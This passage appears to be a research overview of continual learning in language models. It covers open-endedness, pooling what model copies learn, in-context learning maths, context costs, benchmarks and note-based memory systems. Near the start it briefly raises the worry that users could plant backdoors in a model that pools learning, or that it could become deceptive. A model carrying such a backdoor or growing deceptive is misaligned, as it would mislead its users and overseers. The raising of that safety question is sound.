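Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, points out that developers already train each model in several very different stages, which would not work if every stage wiped out the one before. He thinks the larger unsolved problem is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier, just as knowing hundreds of concepts helps a mathematician learn another. He suggests that it may be enough for a model to write notes, retrieve them when it needs them and later distil them into its weights. The expense and difficulty of updating weights frequently or separately for each user often hold this back.

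These arguments leave open whether frequent updates would be safe. In August 2026 Patel asked how a developer would stop users from planting backdoors in a model that pools what it learns from all of them. He knew of little research on how to keep a model from becoming deceptive while its weights are constantly changing.

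## The case that learning in use would make improvement open-ended

Patel asks about backdoors because he expects AI systems to pool what they learn, which he thinks could take them far beyond the experienced employee he usually compares them with. An employee's improvement eventually levels off, but on the most ambitious view of continual learning, a model that learns from its own work never has to stop improving.

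The argument that learning in use would make improvement open-ended has four steps. First, an agent learns things it did not know as it works. Second, it keeps what it learns. Third, this knowledge lets it attempt harder work and learn from that too, which makes it better at learning. Fourth, the world always contains more to learn. Without the third step, the agent would use up the easy lessons and stall at the ones beyond its reach, however much there was left to learn.

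| Step | How it could fail | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Experience yields lessons | The agent can't tell good attempts from bad ones, or learns only the answer to one task | What do weight updates at test time teach a model? |
| Lessons persist | Notes fail to carry the skill, or new training damages old abilities | Can written memory hold skill as well as facts? Can weights be updated repeatedly without forgetting? |
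| Lessons raise the ability to find further lessons | Each lesson helps only with tasks like the one that taught it | Do gains compound without a new training run? |
| Nothing exhausts the supply | The agent learns what its setting has to teach and levels off | Does skill keep growing as context accumulates? |

The section that compares context and weight updates on the same tasks addresses how much each method learns and retains. The section on what each method requires covers resource demands, which could stop improvement even if every step of this argument is correct.

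### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness formally. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or ways of playing Go, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

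Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops studying the system will therefore always meet something harder to predict later, but continued study improves the observer's predictions. Random static on a television fails the novelty condition because a viewer soon learns everything there is to know about it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

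For an agent that repairs software, the artifacts could be the repairs it completes each week, and the observer could be an engineer who follows its work. Suppose that after watching for t weeks, her expected error in predicting week T's repairs is 1 − t/T. After 10 weeks, her error is 0.5 for week 20 and 0.9 for week 100, so later work is harder to predict. After 50 weeks, her error for week 100 falls to 0.5, so watching longer has helped her predict it. This agent would be open-ended, unlike one that learned a single repository's test command and weak points and then made the same sorts of repair for years.

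The definition does not measure skill. The error in this example never exceeds 1, so the surprises can continue forever while growing by smaller and smaller amounts. New work could also be surprising without being better. An agent whose work became too advanced for people to understand would no longer be open-ended for human observers, as Hughes and colleagues point out, even if it was still improving. To show open-ended improvement, the agent's scores on new kinds of task would have to keep rising too.

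Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks, despite their number, and to the limited size of the agent's neural network.

They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data is not open-ended, because an observer who can learn the same data will eventually stop being surprised. But they allow that a frozen model could in principle keep recombining ideas in its context, provided that something outside the model checks which results are valid. Their example is Voyager, which plays Minecraft and saves working skills in a library without changing its model's weights. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) likewise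 places models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. A system with fixed weights could therefore be open-ended if it kept finding new things to do.

### Pooling what many copies learn

Patel argued in June 2025 that copies of a model could learn different jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so that one AI would in effect learn every job at once. If 10,000 copies each worked for a year, the combined model would have 10,000 years of experience, or 250 careers of 40 years, although many copies would learn the same things. Patel thinks such a model might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, without further progress in algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen even if models did not rapidly build smarter successors.

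In August 2026, Patel described one way that learning in use could lead to further learning. The best model attracts more users and harder work, their feedback improves it, and it pulls further ahead. A company that kept its best model to itself for four months would lose four months of that learning. The process depends on customers bringing the work as well as on the model's skill.

Greenblatt, replying to Patel's 2025 essay, pointed out that learning might take so much computation that growth would be slower. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each experience as a person does, with as little computation, that would be enough to produce vastly superhuman AI almost immediately. He inferred that models will either learn less from each experience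 than people do or need more computation to learn as much.

Another difficulty is combining what separate copies of a model learn. Patel concedes that merging many updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one, but expects someone to solve the problem. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, doubts that users always want their copies combined. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says he would rather teach his own copy something specific than compete with 100,000 other people over what a shared model learns.

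Even perfect pooling has a limit, because people do a finite number of jobs. A model that had learned them all would know more than any person, but to keep improving it would have to discover things that no worker could teach it. Its breadth might help by letting it combine ideas from distant fields. Hughes and colleagues note that programs that master a game by playing against themselves can't make discoveries of this kind.

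### Experience as a source of data

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton give a reason to expect such discoveries in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They argue that models are running out of human data good enough to improve them, and that human data cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has thought of yet. Artificial data generated by a fixed method will help only for a while, because a strong agent will outgrow it. The data has to improve as the agent does, which happens when the agent learns from the results of its own actions.

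Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning, using a program that checks proofs. As AlphaProof improved, it could prove harder theorems and learn from those proofs.

Silver and Sutton think the same could happen outside mathematics if agents had long streams of experience and rewards based on real consequences. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and heart rate for months and learn which advice helped. At present, people often judge an agent's answer without seeing what it leads to. Silver and Sutton say the agent then can't discover a better strategy if the judges don't recognise it as better.

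AlphaProof, however, had unusually good feedback. A proof checker gives an exact verdict on demand, whereas a better heart rate may have many causes and take months to appear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents mastered games with precise rewards but did not achieve the same success in the messier real world. They propose using users' reactions to correct the choice of reward signals over time. That might work, but AlphaProof's success is not evidence that it will. Silver and Sutton also expect real-world trials, such as tests of a new drug, to act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement.

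Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent can only ever have a rough picture of the world, so it has to keep adjusting that picture to its current surroundings. This is a good reason to think an agent will always have something to learn, but it doesn't follow that the agent will always get better. A fixed-size agent might forget its old surroundings as it learns about new ones, and so keep learning for years without becoming more capable overall.

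Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that an agent may adapt by any means, including in context, so the argument from experience does not require changing the weights. Sutton is stricter in the Sequoia Capital interview, where he objects that the weights of today's assistants never change. He wants agents to keep forming new concepts as they did in training, and he expects that developers will eventually copy an experienced agent and let it keep learning, rather than train a new one from the internet. Investors have backed the general approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports a $5 billion valuation for Silver's company, which hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

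### The overhang argument

In discussions of AI, an overhang is unused potential that one missing piece could release all at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, applies the idea to memory. A language model already exceeds a person in two kinds of memory, the knowledge in its weights and the hundreds of pages it can hold in context. But nothing passes from the context into the weights. The essay compares the model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the past but can't form new memories. Even these patients can improve at motor skills through practice, while a frozen model carries no improvement from one session to the next.

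The essayist thinks recent designs that update some weights during use could connect the two memories sooner than most people expect. A model might then keep track of its work over several weeks and build up expertise. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, found that this length doubled about every seven months for six years, then about every four to five months from 2024. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 11, and doubling every four and a half months multiplies it by about 40. Many people credit reinforcement learning for the faster growth, and the essayist suggests that continual learning could bring a similar acceleration. But METR's trend compares successive models, each trained by a developer, so it does not show that one model can improve that fast through use.

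The essayist acknowledges that the largest model anyone had trained from scratch with these designs had 1.3 billion weights, and shares Raschka's worry about the cost of separate weights for each user. According to Transformer, an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author of one of the designs, how far his results went towards continual learning. He replied that they might be enough, "but I doubt that." A commenter on the essay blamed missing training data. Books and documents rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so models have little chance to learn that pattern. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with better learning algorithms, because adding them to an existing model would not work. If so, open-ended learning could not begin without at least one more large training run.

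The overhang argument is mainly about making lessons persist and how soon that could happen. It gives less reason to think improvement would then continue forever, which would require lessons to make further learning easier. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, traces this idea to his own work in the 1980s on programs that learn better ways to learn. He distinguishes it from ordinary transfer, where practice on one set of images helps a network learn another set faster. His aim is a system limited only by computability and physics, though he says full self-improvement will also require machines that improve their own hardware. Experiments with self-improving systems, which face diminishing returns, test the idea more directly than this history does.

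AI systems might also improve learning by doing AI research. Kokotajlo thinks flexible learning on the job might otherwise arrive in 2032, but he expects automated researchers to speed up progress so much that it would come within a year of their introduction. Patel replied in December 2025 that he doubts a million copies of a researcher who lacks basic learning abilities could work out how to learn. His reply is convincing only if AI research requires the kind of learning that models lack.

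### How the forecasts stood in late 2026

Anthropic's Sholto Douglas made the most specific forecast, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. He did not claim in that forecast that improvement would be endless, but a solution would let models retain what they learn, which the argument for open-ended improvement requires.

By early December 2026 the forecast had not clearly come true. In August, Patel was still writing about what would change once continual learning worked. In September, in his *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said the most likely explanation included a failure to solve continual learning, though he thought that outcome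 improbable. Javed called the obstacle "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Sutton thinks the goal is within reach. But he said in July that his proposed design could not be built yet and that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (Hu, *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*, 2026, a Chinese news article).

In November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues described a 27-billion-weight language model that can adjust its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) thinks people may come to see this as a turning point. The researchers gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models did better after repairing themselves. However, open-ended improvement requires a model to gain abilities it never had, not just restore one it lost.

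Whether Douglas was right also depends on what counts as a satisfying solution. By Javed's standard, continual learning already existed, because he counts Cursor's regular updates to Composer, though he considers them inefficient. By Patel's standard, an AI editor would have to learn the job as well as a human editor does. Researchers also lacked a good way to measure progress. *Continual Learning Bench* stated in 2026 that no high-quality benchmark for improvement through experience had existed before it.

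## Does skill keep growing as context accumulates?

Amodei and Lambert's view predicts that a frozen model will keep improving as experience accumulates in its context. Several experiments in 2026 measured parts of this long learning curve. Experience in the context helped, often quickly, but there is much less evidence that the improvement continues.

### How earlier text changes later answers

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. In each of the model's layers, a mechanism called attention combines information from the tokens that came before. The layer's frozen weights compute three shorter lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far, converts the results into proportions aᵢ that add up to 1, and mixes the values vᵢ in those proportions:

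aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. Suppose an agent found an unusual test command while working on issue 1. When it is about to run the tests on issue 2, its query matches the keys of the passage where the command appeared, and that passage's values make the agent more likely to use the command again.

In simple cases this works just like a step of training. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), like the house sizes and prices that Amodei gave an early model, and the task is to predict y for a new x. A program could fit a line y = wx by gradient descent on the squared error ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one step gives

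w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

An attention layer produces the same prediction as one step of gradient descent if xᵢ is the key, yᵢ is the value and x is the query, provided that the layer uses the raw products of keys and queries instead of their exponentials. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), η = 0.1 and a starting value of w = 0, one step gives w = 1 and a second gives w = 1.5, closer to the correct value of 2. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises research finding that transformers, the type of network behind language models, approximate gradient descent when trained on problems like this one, and that each added attention layer can perform another step.

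Researchers disagree about how far the comparison extends to full-sized language models. *Learning without training* (2025) treats in-context learning as an implicit update to the weights, but it notes that most related work on standard transformers used prompts made of input–output pairs. An agent's history of commands, errors and half-finished repairs looks very different. A rival explanation is that the context helps the model infer which of the patterns it learned in training applies now. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites work supporting each account, Dai and colleagues (2022) for implicit gradient descent and Xie and colleagues (2021) for implicit Bayesian inference.

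If the model mainly uses the context to identify a familiar pattern, extra examples should stop helping once it has identified that pattern. If the context works more like training, extra examples could keep helping, although the model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in one pass, much as Byrnes argued.

### What a long context costs

The computer running the model stores every token's keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Take a large model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) of dimension 128, and 2 bytes for each number. One token then takes

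2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. The first 2 in the product is there because each head stores both a key and a value. A million tokens take about 330 GB, more than four chips with 80 GB of memory each can hold, and that is for a single session. The same million tokens saved as plain text would take around 4 MB. Nesov's context of 15 million tokens would need about 4.9 TB. Developers can lower these figures by using fewer heads or less precise numbers, but in a design like this one the memory still grows in proportion to the length of the context.

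Compaction saves memory by replacing the history with a summary. In this model, a 200,000-token history takes about 66 GB, while a 2,000-token summary takes about 0.66 GB. Compaction also lets an agent process far more tokens than its context can hold. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software tasks.

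A summary can also remove old mistakes and dead ends, but it is difficult to know when to compact. Many harnesses compact only when the context is nearly full. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* points out that by then, outdated or wrong text may have been affecting the agent's work for many steps. Compacting at regular intervals may interrupt the agent mid-subtask and delete something it still needs. The summary may also omit the reason for an earlier decision, as Patel found with Claude Code.

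### Performance as the context fills

In 2024, after million-token contexts became available, researchers at Google DeepMind found that many-shot prompting, which puts hundreds or thousands of worked examples in the context, often gave better results than using only a few. More recent measurements show that the gains can stop well before the context is full. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), models translated into languages with little training data. Their scores rose with more examples, began to level off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and fell as the examples approached the million-token limit.

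One possible explanation is that attention gets divided among too many tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than every other token before the softmax. It gets about 13% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but about 0.015% among a million. A real model has many attention heads and can learn to produce larger score differences, so this example shows only why length might be a problem.

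*CL-bench* (2026), which is unrelated to *Continual Learning Bench*, tests whether models can learn new material from a supplied context and apply it. Most models solved roughly 25–35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the long contexts, solving 16.2%. But longer contexts in this benchmark also contain more to learn, so the drop does not show how models would perform on the same task with a longer history.

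*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes research in which web-browsing agents completed 40–50% of short tasks, but under 10% once the same tasks were part of a long interaction history, even though the information they needed was still in the context. Most failures came from the agents losing track of the goal and repeating unproductive actions.

The number of steps may hurt an agent's performance more than the amount of text in its context. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) tested agents on chains of 2 to 32 dependent steps. When the agents kept their full history, each doubling of the chain cut the odds of success by about 36%. Adding filler text lowered their scores but did not make the decline significantly steeper. Limiting the context did, cutting the odds by about 50% per doubling. At these rates, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time on two steps would succeed about 61% of the time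 on 32 steps with its full history, and 36% with a limited one. This favours long contexts, though the limit was crude and a careful summary might do less harm.

These studies mostly measure how well a model copes with a long context. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, comes closer to measuring learning. Its agents work on one task for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and getting feedback. There are 134 tasks, including software engineering, scientific analysis, formal proofs and games. Averaged over all of them, an agent's best score so far closely follows the curve

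S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that level, and β sets how steep the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. The first doubling of time added 6.7 points, and the second added 4.1. ByteDance also tried a formula in which every doubling adds the same number of points, but it fit less well, with a typical error of 0.72 points compared with 0.39 for the curve with a ceiling. Scores from 72-hour runs on 18 of the tasks followed a curve of the same shape.

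So the agents' improvement within a task slows down, although ByteDance cautions that S_max is not necessarily an absolute limit. The improvement was not just luck from making more attempts. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. But the agents also kept files, so context explains only part of the improvement. ByteDance tested the effect of context by giving Opus 4.8 either 200,000 or a million tokens of it on 42 tasks. The longer context raised scores by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. If accumulating more text were the main source of continued learning, the gap should have grown as the smaller context filled up.

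*EdgeBench* also supports the prediction that stronger models make better use of experience. On 18 tasks where models had similar scores on their first attempt, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). This doesn't show that the newer model would keep improving for longer. Each run also covers a single task, so *EdgeBench* doesn't measure whether experience on one task helps with the next.

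### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench*, published in June 2026, measures whether an agent's skill keeps growing as context accumulates. It contains 301 problems in six sequences. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure, designed so that a model could not know it from training and the agent has to discover it. Two or three experts in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help in solving them.

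| Sequence | Instances | What the agent does | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 | Reports which radio channels are in use after each scan | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Codebase adaptation | 19 | Fixes bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are |
| Cohort studies | 20 | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients | Which traits predict survival across biased studies |
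| Database exploration | 40 | Answers questions by querying a database | Its tables, abbreviations and units |
| Poker | 120 | Plays against opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's weaknesses |
| Sales prediction | 12 | Forecasts furniture sales in three cities | Growth rates and the effects of price |

In the database sequence, for instance, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer earns 0. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers these details can answer later questions with fewer queries.

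Each system does every sequence twice, once with its experience intact and once as a stateless baseline. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the system achieved:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.05 points on the 40 database questions with its experience and 8.20 without it. Those are averages of 0.551 and 0.205, and the maximum is 1, so the normalised gain is

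(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 43.6%.

Even a perfect learner could not reach 100% here, because that would require making no exploratory queries, even on the first question.

Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context and no special memory system ("plain context") had the highest normalised gain, averaging 25.4% over the six sequences. Claude Code with the same model reached 23.9%. With GPT-5.4, plain context gained 20.1%, a notepad that the model edited gained 7.8%, and ACE, which maintains a growing list of lessons, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost of plain context. Mem0, which saves and retrieves separate memories, gained 20.2%, so plain context did not beat every dedicated memory system. The margins of error are wide (9.1 points for plain context with GPT-5.4), and they understate the uncertainty because each stateless baseline ran only once.

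Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, found similar problems when small models turned past attempts into instructions for themselves. They tested three such methods, including ACE, with three models on five sets of tasks. The best method significantly beat the best simple prompt in only 5 of the 15 combinations of model and task set. The gains tended to be smaller when the models had failed in more varied ways, which suggests the models had trouble drawing general lessons from different mistakes.

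The winning system's average gain was 25.4%, but its gains varied widely between sequences. Applied to each sequence separately, the formula gives gains of about 71% in sales prediction, 23–25% in spectrum monitoring, codebase adaptation and database exploration, 7% in cohort studies and 3% in poker. Without sales prediction, the average would be about 16%. In each sales prediction instance, the agent sees only one store's sales for the past year, but it can keep its files from earlier years. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more data rather than from getting better at forecasting. Scores in this sequence rose by the third instance and then held steady.

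### Learning new things and dropping old beliefs

*Continual Learning Bench* changes the conditions partway through most sequences. A new poker opponent sits down, or an engineer reorganises the database. This makes it possible to split the gain into two parts. Stability comes from the first instance after each change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on, and plasticity comes from the instances after that, when it can adapt. If f is the share of instances that begin a new phase, then

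stability = f × (average gain on those instances) / (maximum − average without experience)

plasticity = (1 − f) × (average gain on the others) / (maximum − average without experience)

Plasticity and stability add up to the normalised gain. Plain context and Claude Code showed the most plasticity, while Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad showed the most stability. GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. But stability is measured on very few instances. In the database sequence, only questions 1 and 21 count towards it, and the agent has no experience yet on question 1.

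The transcripts show agents failing to use what they had already seen. In sales prediction, an agent decided it had forecast too many king-size beds in New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round, it decided it had forecast too few and predicted growth to 580 a year by 2040. It never combined the two lessons, though its only feedback was an overall score that didn't identify which product's forecast was wrong. In cohort studies, an agent gave the same survival estimate for 28 of the 36 groups because it thought their definitions belonged to some other study, even though it had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies.

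Agents can also make mistakes by relying on outdated information. After question 20, the database gains a new column with updated electronics prices but keeps the old column. An agent that continues to use the old column gets wrong answers without an error message. Parth Asawa, who leads the benchmark, said in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) that some models had trouble updating what they had learned about the database even after being explicitly told it had changed.

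Training models to rely more on their context might make this worse. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained models on simple logical operations, varying the number of examples in the context. Models trained with more examples per context showed a larger gap between their results with correct and misleading contexts, even when every model was tested with the same 128 examples. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests caution about Amodei's remedy of training on longer contexts.

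### Results for newer models

In late November 2026, the public leaderboard of *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only 12 systems, all using models released between December 2025 and April 2026. Its figures differ somewhat from the original results. Plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, share the top gain of 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 now leads plain context more clearly, at 22.4% to 18.9%, and the notepad's gain has doubled to 15.6%. These changes make the case against memory systems weaker than it first appeared.

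Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and reported that access to memory files improved its performance at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Asawa told Snorkel AI that Anthropic had also shown Fable doing better than Opus and Sonnet on *Continual Learning Bench*, but he gave no scores.

A post by Anthropic's Lance Martin gives more detail about the database sequence. According to two summaries, Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* and AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5*, Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote down failures and guesses. Fable 5 investigated its failures, checked the explanations and turned them into rules. It verified up to 73% of what it could have checked, compared with 7–33% for Opus 4.7. The newsletter writer kenhuangus instead describes the 73% as the share of deliberately planted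 problems that separate checking agents caught. Under either description, the figure doesn't measure how much performance improved. Together with the card game, the post suggests that Fable 5 keeps better notes than earlier models, which fits the LessWrong essayist's prediction. It doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

### What would settle the question

The sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* are probably too short to show whether skill levels off as context accumulates. Asawa (2026) acknowledges in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that these sequences may not have reached the limits of in-context learning. In an August talk about the benchmark, he asked whether in-context learning would get worse over hundreds or thousands of instances, and whether methods that update weights would then look better. He expects that they will, but the benchmark has not yet tested any such methods.

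A more decisive experiment would run a system through perhaps 1,000 related tasks, with and without its accumulated experience, and plot the gain from experience at each point. In a small database, the curve would flatten simply because the agent had nothing left to learn, so the environment would have to keep growing, for example with new tables that follow some of the old conventions. People would also need to do the same work, since Amodei's comparison is with a human employee. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the existing tasks.

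If people were still improving between instances 500 and 1,000 but the agent had stopped, even with a longer context and a stronger model, then reading and remembering would not fully replace learning on the job. If the agent improved as much as they did, Patel would have to explain why the same thing couldn't happen in an office. A final set of instances from an unfamiliar company's database would show whether the agent had become better at working with databases in general or had only learned this one.

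## Can written memory hold skill as well as facts?

Notes take up much less room than a full history, so an agent can keep using them long after the full history would have filled its context. Researchers disagree about whether notes can also make a frozen model better at its work. The LessWrong essayist expects that they can, while Patel's saxophone story is an argument against it. By late 2026 researchers had tested the idea in simulated banks, households and offices. The results depend heavily on who judges the agent's attempts and on how closely the next task resembles the last.

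### From looking things up to writing lessons

The oldest part of these systems is retrieval. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and puts them into the model's context. Some search programs count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others turn each text into a list of numbers, an embedding, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares the query's list q with each note's list n:

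similarity = q·n / (|q| |n|)

Suppose a bug report about misread dates has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a note about the date parser has (0.8, 0.2), and a note about the test command has (0.1, 0.9). The parser note's cosine similarity to the bug report is 0.99, and the test-command note's is 0.22. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. A search that returns only the best match will miss the command the agent needs to check its repair.

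In the original form of RAG, people write the documents. Three systems from 2023 let the agent write its own. With Reflexion, a model that failed at a task wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, saved its skills as working code that later programs could call. *CLIN*, from the Allen Institute for AI, kept written lessons over repeated trials in a simulated science laboratory, where it beat Reflexion by 23 points. Later systems, including Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE, add to one shared collection of lessons as new tasks arrive.

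### How an attempt becomes a lesson

A system like this records an attempt, judges it, extracts a lesson, stores the lesson, retrieves it for a later task, and revises or deletes it if it turns out to be wrong. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced ACE, which divides most of this work among three roles, all played by the same model.

The generator attempts the task, recording its reasoning, its actions and their results, and marks which existing notes helped or misled it. The reflector uses this record to identify why the attempt succeeded or failed, then writes a lesson, which it can refine over several rounds. The curator turns the lesson into short entries for a "playbook" that the generator reads on the next task. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or done harm. An ordinary program, not a model, adds the new entries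 and removes near-duplicates. In the repository example, the record would show one test command failing and another working, the reflector would identify the reason, and the curator would add an entry with the right command.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a playbook and 59.4% with one that ACE had built from separate training tasks. When the reflector had no correct solutions and relied on signs such as whether the code ran, the average was still 57.2%. The test tasks were new, so the playbook must have held more than answers. It probably also held much about how the apps' commands behave. A simpler version, with no separate reflector and only one pass through the training tasks, reached 55.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from keeping detailed notes at all.

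The reflector can learn from code that crashes, but many tasks give no such sign of failure. In FiNER, for example, a model labels items in financial reports. When ACE learned as it went and received the right answer after each question, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7%. Without the answers, accuracy fell to 67.3% because the playbook filled up with misleading lessons. But on Formula, a set of financial calculations, ACE gained 11 points without the answers, while Dynamic Cheatsheet lost 5.

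### When a model rewrites its whole memory

Rewriting a memory in full can destroy it. Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite its entire memory after each task, and Zhang and colleagues followed one such memory on AppWorld. At step 60 it contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. They call this context collapse. A model that has to reproduce a long document tends to summarise it instead, and one bad summary can erase everything the agent has learned. ACE avoids this because its curator proposes individual entries instead of rewriting the playbook.

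Small losses also add up. If each rewrite kept any given detail with a probability of 99%, about 37% of the details would survive 100 rewrites. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studies this problem in experiments that include a small model merging lessons about household tasks into a memory of at most 50 entries, over as many as 100 stages. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) adds that users may not notice the decline, because an agent can keep answering fluently after it can no longer tell similar memories apart and has lost the exact figure that matters.

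### Finding the right lesson in a growing store

A playbook that never loses anything keeps getting longer, which becomes a problem if the agent reads all of it for every task. If each task adds a 100-token lesson, the agent will read about 100,000 tokens of lessons for the thousandth task and about 50 million over all 1,000 tasks. If it retrieved only ten lessons per task, it would read at most one million tokens in total.

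*Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) applies this principle in GraphMemory, a modified version of ACE. GraphMemory stores each lesson as a point in a network and links lessons that may be useful together. A model reads a short index of the lessons and picks a few as starting points. An ordinary program then follows links from those lessons, preferring links that have helped before, until it reaches a fixed limit. Only the lessons it reaches go into the context. The program could find the missing test command by following a link from the date-parser note.

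| Task and model | Accuracy before learning | GraphMemory | ACE | Tokens used to build the memory (GraphMemory / ACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 81% | 85% | 20 million / 131 million |
| Formula, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 84% | 83% | 8 million / 42 million |
| FiNER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 75% | 78% | 57 million / 327 million |

GraphMemory used 81–85% fewer tokens to build its memory. Its accuracy is harder to assess because the Formula test had only 200 questions, so a four-point difference amounts to eight questions. On FiNER with Haiku, GraphMemory did not improve on the untrained model. ACE improved quickly, then levelled off or declined as its playbook approached a limit of 80,000 tokens, while GraphMemory improved more slowly but for longer. The study is preliminary and covers two financial tasks, but it shows that an agent can do without most of its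 playbook on any given question.

### Using a lesson before trusting it

Most memory systems write their lessons after a task has ended, which is too late to help with that task. Writing them during the task is risky because the agent doesn't yet know how it will turn out. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StepLearn, which deals with this risk by letting the agent use a lesson at once without relying on it later.

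After an informative step, such as an error message, a small second model writes down when a piece of advice applies, what to do, and what should happen as a result. One copy of this lesson can guide the agent from the very next step, and the system deletes that copy when the task ends. It keeps another copy hidden from the agent. When the agent takes a relevant kind of action in a later task, the system fixes the lesson's prediction beforehand and compares it with the result. If n later tasks give a clear verdict and n⁺ of them support the lesson, the agent may use it permanently once

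n⁺ ≥ 2 and n⁺/n ≥ 0.67.

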